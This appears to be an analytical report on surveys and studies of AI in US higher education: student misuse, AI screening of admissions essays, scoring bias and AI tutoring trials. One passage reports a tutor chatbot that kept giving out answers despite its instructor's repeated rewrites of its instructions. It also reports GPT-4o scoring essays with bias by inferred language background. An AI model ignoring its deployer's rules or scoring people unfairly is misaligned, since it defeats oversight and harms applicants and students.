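If 11% of students use AI to get problem-set answers, a student with six acquaintances has a 50% chance of knowing at least one who does. For pasting text, the share is 8%, and it takes nine acquaintances to reach 50%. So the peer figures for the two worst uses could be accurate even if students were completely honest about themselves.

This explanation should apply to the other uses as well, but it doesn't fit the figures for explaining concepts. If each student has six acquaintances, and each acquaintance has a 0.61 probability of using AI to explain concepts, 99.6% of students would know someone who does, but only 58% said their peers did. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon make a similar point. They cannot rule out that students reported the worst behaviour they had seen, but the figures for self and peers match well on several other questions. The explanation could still be partly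 right if students notice and talk about cheating more than they notice someone asking a chatbot to explain a concept.

The order of the questions may also have mattered, because students answered about their peers before answering about themselves. Some may have wanted to set themselves apart after saying that others use AI to avoid learning, which would widen the gap between the two answers. Others may have found it easier to admit to something they had just called common, which would narrow it. Asking half the students in the opposite order would show which effect was larger.

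On this evidence, students' reports of their own misuse are a minimum, and their estimates of other students' misuse are a very unreliable guide to the true rate. Even the list experiment, which gives the largest correction, puts the two crudest forms of misuse well below a majority. The true figures are probably closer to what students say about themselves than to what they say about each other, though a better estimate would require a list experiment with current American students.

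### What other student surveys add

Several surveys have asked about essays, probably the use that worries the public most. *College students, professors are making their own AI rules* (Gaines, 2026) reports that in a July 2025 poll by Inside Higher Ed and Generation Lab, about 85% of undergraduates used AI for coursework and roughly 19% used it to write full essays. At Michigan, 63% of respondents used AI in writing or editing, and 28% of those, or about 18% of all respondents, had it produce a first draft. About 9% of all respondents had it produce an entire text. These figures are close to Dartmouth's 23% for drafting essays and 8% for pasting text, despite the different samples and wording. The agreement gives some confidence in the measurements, but students could be under-reporting by a similar amount in each survey.

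A much larger survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a higher education charity, asked students why they use AI as well as what they use it for. It covered 1,433 associate degree students and 2,368 bachelor's degree students in October 2025. According to Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, 57% use AI in their coursework at least weekly, including about one in five who use it daily.

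Among students who use AI at least monthly, nearly nine in ten said that understanding complex material was an important reason for using it, and 46% called it extremely important. Nearly as many said that saving time on assignments and getting better grades were important. Students could rate several reasons as important, and evidently most have more than one. If Quinnipiac had let the public answer "both", that might well have been the most popular answer.

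The tasks students use AI for are similarly mixed. Sixty-four percent said they used it daily or weekly for help with coursework they did not understand, 60% to check answers, 54% to summarize lectures or notes, and 36% to write papers. These percentages presumably apply only to AI users, since only 57% of all students use AI every week. The share of all students who regularly write papers with AI would be somewhat below 36%, but it could still be higher than in the Dartmouth survey. "Writing papers" may also include getting help with a paper the student mostly wrote.

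Gallup recruited its respondents from an opt-in online panel. Students who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other students, so the 57% could be too high. Gallup's survey has the advantage over the Dartmouth survey of including associate-degree students, who used AI at a similar rate to bachelor's students.

Differing campus rules make it harder to say what counts as avoiding learning. In the same survey, 42% of students said their school discouraged AI use, 11% said it prohibited AI, 35% said it encouraged limited use, and 7% said it encouraged free use. A student who has AI outline a paper may be cheating in one course and following instructions in another. A student may also break a rule and still learn, for example by asking a chatbot to explain a proof in a course that bans AI.

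The best evidence that the same students use AI both to learn and to avoid learning comes from a survey at Middlebury College in Vermont. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, emailed every student there between December 2024 and February 2025 and got usable answers from 634 of about 2,760. They weighted the answers to match the college's mix of majors. They also asked instructors and undergraduates elsewhere to judge, for each of ten tasks, whether AI helps the student do the work or does it for them.

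The two most common tasks were at opposite ends of that scale. Among AI users, 85.1% used it to explain concepts, which most judges regarded as working with the student, and 79.1% used it to summarize texts, which most regarded as doing the student's work. These figures total 164.2%, so at least 64% of AI users must have done both. Some students described AI as a tutor for when office hours were unavailable, and others said they used it to save time when they were busy.

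Contractor and Reyes also found that students with below-median grades used AI more often: 68.5% used it at least a few times a month, compared with 54.1% of those above the median. This difference is consistent with either answer to the poll question, since weaker students may be using AI to avoid work or to get the extra help they need.

College students' use of AI may be levelling off as younger students catch up. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports that 62% of students from middle school to college used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May, but that college use stayed fairly steady. The figures come from RAND's nationally representative youth panel, which is a sounder basis than an opt-in sample. In December, 67% of those students said that more use of AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking. As in the Dartmouth survey, many students who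 use AI also worry about it.

### What faculty report

Professors are far more worried than the public. In the *Elon/AAC&U national survey* of 1,057 faculty in November 2025, 95% feared that students would become over-reliant on AI. But that is a prediction about AI's effects, and a professor could make it while believing that most students currently use AI to learn.

The College Board (2026), which runs the SAT admissions test, came closer to asking about conduct in a survey of more than 3,000 faculty. 74% said that students were using AI to write essays. The question has the same weakness as the one about peers, because a professor can truthfully say yes after catching one student. If each student in a class of 30 has an 8% chance of pasting AI text, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. A professor with several classes a year would be almost certain to have such a student.

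Professors also get a skewed picture because they see the finished essay and rarely the work that led to it. They can sometimes spot a pasted answer, but they see no sign that a student spent an hour getting a chatbot to explain supply and demand. Chirikov points out that instructors also suspect AI in work that may not involve it, and that proving AI use takes a lot of time.

Faculty surveys can also have very low response rates, as Fried's on AI skills did, and the professors who feel most strongly about AI may be the most likely to reply. The two surveys are good evidence that concern is widespread among faculty, but not of how many students avoid learning.

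### What records of actual use can show

Records of chatbot conversations contain what students typed, so they don't depend on students describing their AI use honestly. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a study of such records in April 2025. Its researchers started with a million conversations from accounts with university email addresses and narrowed them to 574,740 academic ones from an 18-day period, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*.

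They sorted the conversations by whether the student wanted a problem solved or content produced, and by whether the student went back and forth with Claude or just asked for the result. Each of the four combinations made up 23% to 29% of conversations. In 47% of conversations, the student just asked for the result, with little back-and-forth.

That 47% matches the share of adults who told Quinnipiac that students use AI to avoid learning, but only by coincidence. The length of a conversation reflects effort to some degree, but it is a weak sign of whether a student is learning. A direct request could be "write my essay" or "what is a standard deviation?", and Anthropic noted that many direct conversations had legitimate purposes, such as asking about concepts. A student might also spend an hour going back and forth with Claude to perfect an essay that Claude is writing.

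Computer science students were also overrepresented, making up 38.6% of the users but only 5.4% of US students. The sample relied on university email addresses, so it could include staff and would miss students who use a personal address. Most students use ChatGPT, and those who choose Claude may use AI differently.

OpenAI's figures cover a more popular product but are less specific. College-age users send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning, so studying is a major use. But messages related to learning could include requests for homework answers as well as requests for explanations.

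Logs and surveys broadly agree where they overlap. Contractor and Reyes say the tasks their students reported were similar to those in the Claude logs and in ChatGPT logs at another American university. This similarity makes it less likely that students are inventing their educational uses of AI. It is weaker evidence about how many students misuse AI, because a few heavy users can produce many of the logged conversations.

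Chat logs can't directly show why a student used AI. A student who pastes in a problem may want to copy the answer, check their own, or learn a method for the next one. The logs also don't record the course's rules or what the student did after the chat. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to link the conversations to the assignments and then to a test taken without AI.

Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, tried something like the last step when he compared his students' results with AI available to their results in an in-person exam. About half of their apparent knowledge disappeared, according to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*. A drop that large suggests that many students had relied on AI for answers. But this was one class in one term, and students may do worse in an exam room for other reasons, such as time pressure and having no notes.

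### How far the evidence supports each answer

The evidence favors the 42% who answered "learn" if "more likely" refers to the number of uses. Getting something explained was the most common use in the Dartmouth and Middlebury surveys, and getting help with material students did not understand was the most common in Gallup's. The logs are at least compatible with this. The main doubt is about summarizing, which was nearly as common as explanation at Middlebury and could count as either learning or avoiding learning.

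There is little evidence that most students mainly use AI to avoid learning. Fewer than a quarter of students in the Dartmouth survey said they drafted essays with AI, and about one in ten or fewer admitted to the crudest shortcuts. Even if the true figures for those shortcuts were three times as high, most students would not be taking them. But most students who use AI quite likely let it sometimes do work they were supposed to do themselves.

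The evidence better supports the 47% who said "avoid" if they were thinking of temptation. Saving time is one of the main reasons students give for using AI, and 39% feel pressure to keep up with their peers. In Chirikov's study, 26% of daily AI users had used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users, although students inclined to cheat may use AI more. According to *AI is changing how students learn* (Medzerian, 2025), a University of Southern California study found that most students used tools like ChatGPT as a shortcut unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use. If so, the answer to Quinnipiac's question depends partly on the course.

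None of this evidence shows how much students learn when they use AI to learn. At Middlebury, 68.5% believed AI improved their understanding of course material, but a clear explanation can make people think they understand more than they do. Experiments with AI tutors test learning directly by comparing what students can do afterwards without help.

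## AI screening of college applications: 59% opposed, 30% in favour

Respondents to the Higher Ed Poll objected to AI screening more than to AI tutoring. In question 34, 59% opposed colleges using AI tools to screen new student applications, 30% supported it and 10% had no opinion. More than half were opposed in every age group, party and other group for which Quinnipiac published figures.

Quinnipiac left "screening" undefined, so respondents may have had in mind anything from typing up transcripts to scoring essays or rejecting applicants.

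### What colleges use AI for

Four months before the poll, Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, described what several colleges were doing or testing for the Associated Press. The uses differ mainly in how much judgement the software exercises:

| College | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | Enters transfer students' earlier courses into a database | Evaluate the applicant |
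| Stony Brook University (in tests) | Summarizes essays and recommendation letters, picking out facts such as a serious illness | Read the summary alongside the transcript |
| University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | Supplies "data points" about the essay and transcript | Evaluate the whole application |
| Virginia Tech | Gives each essay a score | Give their own score, settle large differences and decide |
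| California Institute of Technology | Interviews applicants on video about research they submitted | Review the interview |

Georgia Tech's tool is the most purely administrative. Staff used to enter each course by hand, and the college expects the software to reduce mistakes and let transfer applicants learn sooner how many credits they will receive. Applicants can check the result against the courses they took and the grades they got, but they have no comparable record for checking an essay score.

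None of these colleges said it let AI make admissions decisions. In a September 2026 letter, the House Committee on Education and Workforce mentioned reports that some colleges use AI for final decisions or are considering it, but it named no colleges. Ruby Bhattacharya, who chairs the admission practices committee of the National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC), told Gecker that AI use in admissions is too new for anyone to say how common it is.

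### From an application to a score

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, give an unusually detailed account of how software can turn an application into numbers. They built their system to study 7,462 past applications to an American master's programme in public policy, and the programme did not use it to choose students. A college that wanted to screen applicants would need much the same steps, however. For transcripts, they were:

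1. A small language model works out which way up each scanned page is. The software then turns the page, sharpens the contrast and removes any watermark.
2. A document-reading program converts the page to text.
3. A language model extracts the details of each course, such as its title, credits and grade.
4. The model puts those details into a fixed set of fields and converts foreign grades to the American four-point scale. About half the applicants had studied at institutions outside the United States, so this step matters a good deal.
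5. The software calculates 155 measures from the fields, including the average grade in mathematics and whether grades rose or fell over time.

A language model similarly rated each recommendation letter on criteria such as the strength of the endorsement and how well the writer seemed to know the applicant. It also extracted job titles, length of service and type of employer from CVs.

Essays needed more judgement. The model scored each one from 1 to 5 on seven qualities: grammar, style, clarity, response to the prompt, voice, commitment to public service, and leadership. Some rules were mechanical. An essay with at most one surface error got 5 for grammar, and one with 11 or more got 1.

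The researchers then had to decide how much each quality should count. They asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, and chose the weights that best predicted the officers' ratings. In symbols, the overall score is

w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + … + w7 × s7

where each s is the model's score for one quality and each w is its weight. The model supplies the scores, but the weights come from people. If the officers care more about voice than grammar, the formula will too.

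An early mistake affects the final result. If the software misreads a C as an A, the mathematics average will be wrong, and someone who sees only the average will have no reason to doubt it.

Colleges can stop at different points in this process. One that stops at the transcript measures saves its staff some data entry. Another might combine all the measures into a single score, rank applicants by it and have people read only the top half. That college could truthfully say that a person made every offer of admission, even though nobody had read the applications in the bottom half. So a college's claim that humans make the final decisions doesn't mean that a human reads every application.

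### Virginia Tech's essay reader

Virginia Tech, a public university, announced in July 2025 that an AI model would replace one of the two people who had been scoring each application essay (Virginia Tech, 2025). A person still reads every essay. The university received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before, for a class of about 7,000.

Applicants write four short essays, each scored on a 12-point scale. Under the old system, two people scored each essay, and a third read it if their scores were more than four points apart. Now one person and the AI model each give a score, and a second person reads the essay if the scores differ by more than two points.

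According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the university's own researchers trained and tested the model, which is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Louis Hickman, a psychologist who studies machine learning and work, led the team. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost in charge of enrolment, told *College Admissions News* in August 2025 that the model had learned from the last few admission cycles, to make sure "we're getting the answer that we're hoping to see". It also learned from the scoring rubric, according to Gecker.

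Espinoza estimated that the model would save at least 8,000 hours, which is roughly consistent with the published figures. Four essays from each of 57,622 applicants make about 230,000 essays. At two minutes each, reading them all once takes about 7,700 hours, or 38 hours for each of the university's 200 readers. But a second person has to read the essays on which the model and the human disagree, which reduces the saving. If one essay in ten needed a second person, the saving would fall to about 6,900 hours.

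The main benefit Virginia Tech promised applicants was a decision in late January, about a month earlier than usual. It also said the change would let it maintain the quality of its reviews without raising application fees.

Virginia Tech says the AI only confirms the human score, which suggests that the human score stands when the two scores are close. If so, a model that scores slightly too low does little harm, but applicants lose some protection against a harsh reader. A second reader's score could offset the first under the old system, but now it can do so only if the model's score differs from the first reader's by more than two points.

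If the university averages the two scores instead, small errors by the model matter more. Suppose the model scored applicants from one background a point too low on every essay. That error alone would seldom bring in a second reader, but it would lower the average score by half a point on each essay and the total for four essays by two points.

Espinoza said in the August interview that the researchers had shown their system to be as effective as a real person. Neither the announcement nor the FAQs includes figures to support this, such as how often the model agreed with human readers, how often a second person had to step in, or how scores differed between groups of applicants. Virginia Tech said it would continue to evaluate outcomes, and those three figures would be the obvious ones to publish from its first year.

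AACRAO's *Admissions in the Age of AI*, a conference session for registrars and admissions officers, presented Virginia Tech's "human+machine" model as a case study. Espinoza said several other colleges had been in touch but were waiting to see how the public reacted.

### Assisting with a decision and making it

Quinnipiac's question can't show whether its respondents would accept an arrangement like Virginia Tech's. A Rutgers survey is more informative because it gave people a middle option. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the latest results of the university's National AI Opinion Monitor. Researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about AI's role in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure.

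Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on any of these decisions without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI should not be used at all. For hiring, 34% accepted AI as an assistant that did not make the final call, as did 26% for parole. Rutgers' announcement has no separate figures for college admission, but its ranges leave roughly 36% to 55% who would neither bar AI from admissions nor let it decide alone. That group includes people who would let AI assist and any who gave no opinion.

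Quinnipiac's 59% could include some people who would accept AI as an assistant but had no way to say so. That would help explain why the figure is 5 to 14 points higher than the share in the Rutgers survey who would bar AI altogether.

The two surveys also differ in other ways that could produce a gap of this size. Unlike Quinnipiac, Rutgers used a non-random online sample. It set quotas and weighted the results, including by internet use, but the sample may still lean towards people who are comfortable with technology, as Gallup's student panel may. The ordinary margin of error doesn't apply to a non-random sample.

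*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) shows a better way to measure opinion on AI screening. Respondents said how acceptable it would be for AI to make a decision and then, separately, what mix of human and AI control would be best. They did this for seven uses of AI, including hiring and loans but not college admission. If Quinnipiac had asked both questions, its results would show how many opponents objected to any use of AI and how many only wanted a person in charge.

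Even with a middle option available, about half of the Rutgers respondents wanted no AI at all in these decisions, so a college that promises to use AI only as an assistant can still expect many people to object.

Disclosure is much less controversial. In the same survey, 77% wanted schools to say when AI evaluates students, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

### How closely AI and human scores agree

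The case for AI essay scoring depends largely on whether the software gives the scores a trained person would give. Researchers usually measure this with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the actual disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement expected by chance:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

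Squaring makes a two-point difference count four times as much as a one-point one. Suppose the average squared difference between a person's scores and a model's is 1.5, and it would be 5 if the model's scores were shuffled among the essays. The QWK is then 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are good and those below 0.20 are poor.

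*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Agreement between AI and human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the studies that used this measure found values above 0.30. The results and methods varied too much to calculate a meaningful average.

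Some of the lower figures are probably out of date. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were the most common models in those studies, and both are far weaker than current ones. But a better model would not remove all the disagreement, because human readers also disagree with each other. The essays are also a problem, because 55 of the 65 studies used language-learning tasks, and an admissions reader looks for other things, such as a reason to believe that an applicant will contribute to the university.

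Newer studies also suggest that colleges should test a system on their own essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a QWK of about 0.6 for overall scores from Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and run. The models in that study tended to judge mechanical features of writing more strictly than people did. The researchers recommend having people score a small set of essays, measuring how far the model's scores differ from theirs, and correcting for the difference. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. Good results at one college are therefore weak evidence about another.

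The evidence closest to college admissions comes from Isley and colleagues, whose automated scores had a correlation of 0.70 with admissions officers' ratings. That means they accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings (0.70 squared is 0.49). The other half reflects qualities the software missed and inconsistency among the officers. A score that accurate is useful as a second opinion, but it would be hard to justify rejecting anyone based on it alone.

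### Consistency and bias

Apart from speed, Espinoza's main argument for the software is its consistency. "The AI does not get tired," he told Gecker. "It doesn't get grumpy." Human readers who spend an average of two minutes on an essay, and read thousands of them, surely do vary from day to day.

Consistency helps only if the scores are fair, though, because a consistent reader repeats the same mistakes. Under Virginia Tech's old system, each of the 200 readers scored about 2,300 essays on average, or 1% of the total, and a second reader also scored each essay. A reader biased against a certain kind of essay would affect some of that 1%, while a model with the same bias would affect every essay of that kind among all 230,000.

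A model can learn prejudice from the people whose decisions it is trained on. If past readers tended to mark down essays by people who grew up speaking another language, a model trained to predict their scores will be more accurate if it marks them down too. Removing names and nationalities from the files may not prevent this. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could guess a writer's gender, and whether English was their first language, from an essay. The essays came from a collection of more than 25,000. When the model gave a definite answer, it was right 86% to 96% of the time about gender and 75% to 87% about language.

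GPT-4o's scores were biased whether or not it identified a writer's language background correctly, but the bias was larger when it did. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native.

Good overall accuracy can hide this kind of problem. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested a model on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, by writers with 11 different first languages. The model was good at sorting essays into three proficiency levels, but within each level its scores were systematically higher or lower depending on the writer's first language. The study couldn't determine whether this was bias or a real difference in ability, because it had only the three broad levels to compare against, not the original scores. A college with detailed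 human scores could settle the question for its own applicants if it checked the results separately for each group.

Applicants would struggle to discover such errors. Many applicants to Chapel Hill didn't know the university was using AI to evaluate grammar and writing style until the student newspaper reported it in January 2025. After many complaints, the university updated its admissions website to explain the practice. Virginia Tech adds another reading when the scores differ widely, but its FAQs don't mention any way for applicants to see the AI score or request a second human reader.

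### Human readers and AI-written essays

Human reading, the alternative to AI screening, also has faults. Isley and colleagues found evidence of one in how admissions officers respond to essays they suspect were written by AI.

The programme they studied has banned generative AI in applications since 2023. Using GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, they estimated that 56% of applicants in 2025 still submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI. The tool flagged virtually no essays from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, so it seems to rarely mistake human writing for AI text. It probably missed some AI text, which would make 56% too low.

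The programme did not run essays through a detector, but using AI still seems to have hurt applicants' chances. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission, after the researchers controlled for hundreds of other differences between applicants. AI-written essays were better on average, which had hidden part of the penalty. When the researchers also controlled for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical AI user. AI users could still differ from other applicants in ways that the files don't record.

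The researchers asked the five officers to judge whether essays were written by a person or by AI. The officers did better than chance but made many mistakes. GPTZero classified as AI 68% of the essays they thought were AI-written, so nearly a third probably weren't. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for the essays' quality and whether AI had really written them. Some applicants may therefore have lost marks for using AI when they had written their essays themselves. About half the essays in the experiment were AI-written, and a larger share of the officers' suspicions would be wrong where fewer applicants use AI.

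This weakens the case for relying on readers' instincts. A college that bans AI could use a detector, which is more accurate than its staff, and have a person look into each flagged essay before anyone lowers a score. It should also tell applicants what it is doing. Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants who are the first in their families to go to college, argues in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* that admissions offices should be open about their detection policies and procedures.

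AI-written essays also make automated scoring less useful. Isley and colleagues found that after ChatGPT was released, essays improved greatly in grammar, style and clarity, but only modestly in substance. Software that rewards good grammar now partly rewards chatbot use. Colleges can't ignore the problem because, according to *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), essays are the third most important part of an application, after grades and test scores, and have become more prominent since the pandemic.

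### Rules and congressional inquiries

On 7 September 2026 Tim Walberg, the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and studies for Congress. Mitchell (2026), in *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*, broke the news the same day. The headline makes the inquiry sound more confrontational than it is. Walberg did not accuse any college of wrongdoing or demand documents from one. He asked the GAO to find out:

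- how colleges use AI in choosing students and awarding their own scholarships, and how widespread this is
- how they check that the results are accurate and impartial
- how some of them identify and deal with applicants' own use of AI, and how well they think this works

Walberg presented colleges' use of AI partly as a response to the number of applications. The Common Application, a service that lets people apply to many colleges with one form, handled 9.4 million first-year applications in 2025–26, 5% more than the year before. He also suggested that applicants' use of AI could increase the number further, which would give colleges another reason to automate. The letter places no new duties on colleges.

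In an earlier inquiry, the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees wrote in October 2025 to two consulting firms, the College Board and two software companies about algorithms that help set tuition prices and the applicant data they use. The chairmen warned that colleges using a common pricing formula were probably breaking antitrust law (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). The letter to the College Board also covered software for admissions and financial aid, according to MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025).

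The rule that bears most directly on essay scoring comes from the Supreme Court's 2023 decision, which ended race-based affirmative action in admissions but left room for applicants to write about how race had affected their lives. An AI reader may therefore receive essays that reveal an applicant's race, and a college could face legal trouble if race itself changed the score. The GPT-4o study tested guesses about gender and language, not race, but it shows how much a model can infer from writing. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied now withholds data on race from its admissions officers but still collects them for administrative purposes. A college that does the same could use the data to check its software for bias without showing them to anyone who makes admissions decisions.

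The admissions profession's guidance on AI is voluntary. In autumn 2025 NACAC added a section on AI to its ethics guide, urging colleges to use it in keeping with "transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for student dignity". Those principles don't set a standard for accuracy or a remedy for applicants whose essays the software scores wrongly. The GAO's findings on how colleges check their results could help fill that gap, especially if they include the agreement rates and group comparisons missing from Virginia Tech's announcements.

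## AI tutoring: 52% opposed, 44% in favour

In question 35 of the Higher Ed Poll, 52% of adults said they would oppose colleges using AI to tutor students, and 44% said they would support it. Only 5% gave no opinion, half the share who gave none on AI screening. The opponents' 8-point lead is just outside its margin of error.

Few people declined to answer, although Quinnipiac's question did not specify whether the AI would replace human tutors, supplement them, or help students who have no tutor.

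### Replacing human tutors or adding to them

As with AI screening, a single question can't distinguish people who object to any use of AI from people who object only to replacing humans. The Sine Institute's question about AI tutoring has the same limitation.

A pollster could close the gap by splitting the sample. Half the respondents would hear "in place of human tutors" and half "in addition to human tutors", and the difference between the results would show how much replacement matters. In a survey like Quinnipiac's, each half would have an effective sample of about 392, so the margin of error on the difference would be

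1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 392) = 0.07

or 7 points. If replacement is most of what people object to, the difference should be much larger than that.

Some arrangements are harder to classify because a college that adopted them would be using AI to tutor students, but a human tutor would still take part in every conversation. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial that Google and the education company Eedi ran in five UK secondary schools. An AI model drafted messages to students, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. Students did at least as well as those who had human tutors alone. In another study, human tutors received live suggestions from a language model. The share of students who mastered a topic rose by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors' students gained most.

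### How an AI tutor differs from an ordinary chatbot

An ordinary chatbot normally solves an equation when a student asks it to. An AI tutor usually runs on the same kind of language model, but it should first ask what the student has tried. Most of the difference comes from what the developer or instructor adds to the model.

The main addition is a set of standing instructions, which the model receives along with the student's messages. They might tell it to start with a hint, ask the student to explain a step, and hold back the full solution until the student has made an attempt. The instructions don't always work. In the trial reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), one professor rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, but "it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

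Many AI tutors also draw on course materials, through a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The instructor chooses which readings, slides and lecture transcripts the tutor may use.
2. When a student asks a question, the software searches those materials for relevant passages.
3. It adds the passages to the student's question and sends both to the language model.
4. The model writes an answer based on the passages, often with links to them.

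This makes the tutor more likely to use the course's own definitions and methods, although the model can still misread or ignore a passage.

Finally, the instructor may limit how much the tutor helps with graded work. A student in the 19-university trial liked that the tool "doesn't give answers to my hw questions right away". The limit applies only inside the tutor, so a student who wants the answer can still ask another chatbot.

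Tutoring software is much older than ChatGPT. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* explains that earlier programs chose from responses their developers had written in advance. They therefore struggled with questions the developers hadn't anticipated. A language model can respond to a student's own wording and follow-up questions, which makes it more flexible but also harder to restrict.

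### The University of Maryland's study assistant

The University of Maryland has built an AI tutor of this kind, the Virtual Study Assistant, and tested it before offering it to everyone. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and works inside the university's online course system. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that it answers students' questions around the clock, mainly from each course's own documents, slides and video transcripts. Instructors can set it to answer directly, which is the default, or to guide students towards an answer.

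Provost Jennifer King Rice asked for a study before the university gave the assistant to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Rice is a co-author, but this is less of a concern because the results did not favour the university's product.

The trial took place in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get the assistant. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 15 instructors got it. Students in their classes could choose whether to use it.

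Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower in classes with the assistant. On a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates a drop of 0.29 SD across all courses, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

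These are large effects for a tool that hardly anyone used. Only about 15% of students with access tried the assistant even once, and about 40% of those had a single session, so about 9% of students came back to it. If the assistant had lowered grades only by harming the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about

0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 SD

which is enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Asking a chatbot a few questions could hardly do that.

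Liu and colleagues think the assistant may have affected students who never opened it. They argue that its presence in a course may have made using AI seem more acceptable or expected, and so changed how students worked, including with other chatbots. The blogger L O L G O P notes in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026) that grades also fell among non-users, which fits this explanation.

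The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the two groups of instructors differed by chance. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that the reported effects aren't believable given how little students used the tutor. Random assignment balances groups well when it assigns thousands of students, but this trial assigned only 30 instructors. If instructors' average grades typically differ by 0.5 SD because some mark more strictly, two random groups of 15 would differ by 0.36 SD or more about one time in 20, even without AI. The same-course comparison probably used fewer instructors, which would make a chance gap of that size more likely. Participation has a similar problem, because instructors who set fewer online quizzes will record less participation from every student.

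The trial is better evidence of how students and instructors use an optional chatbot. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Only two instructors had the guided mode on at the end of the term, so the trial provides little evidence about tutors that give hints first. Rice told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The wider rollout is still on hold.

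### Tools designed by instructors at 19 universities

The largest college trial had a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues recruited 42 instructors, mostly at American universities, who taught applied science and mathematics courses such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. About 7,200 students took part between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

Each instructor wrote a plan for using AI in a particular class. The plan had to include something the instructor had designed or customized, so letting students use ChatGPT for homework didn't count. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would carry out their plans immediately and which would wait at least one term. Both groups received technical help.

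The researchers compared each class with its own past results, an approach called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the AI classes) − (change in the waiting classes)

If the average exam score rises from 70 to 75 in the AI classes and from 70 to 72 in the others, the estimated effect is 3 points, or 0.3 SD if the standard deviation is 10 points. An instructor who always marks strictly doesn't distort this estimate, because the strictness affects the earlier scores too. Such differences in marking are more likely to distort the Maryland comparison of final grades.

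The AI classes gained 0.32 SD, with a 95% range of 0.06 to 0.59. All the scores came from supervised, in-person exams without AI, most of them on paper. A second estimate, based on class averages, was 0.26 SD and is probably safer because it includes students in the AI classes who did not agree to share their individual scores. Course evaluations and measures of engagement such as attendance showed no clear change.

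There are several reasons for caution. The instructors volunteered and were willing to design something, so they may have been unusually keen on AI. They also knew which of their classes had AI. The scores came from the courses' own exams, so a slightly easier exam in an AI term would look like better learning. The researchers also excluded ten class-terms whose exams did not reliably prevent AI use. This makes sense in a study of what students can do unaided, but it was not planned in advance.

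The classes used AI for more than tutoring. Eighteen had AI tutors for practice and exam preparation, 19 had coaching tools that questioned students about their reasoning, and 25 had tools for finding course materials and managing logistics. Others had students interview simulated clients or managers. Most classes combined several tools, and the trial was too small to show which ones helped.

### A purpose-built tutor in Harvard physics

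The most favourable college result comes from a much shorter experiment. For *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and his colleagues at Harvard built an AI tutor for an introductory physics course and tested it on two lessons.

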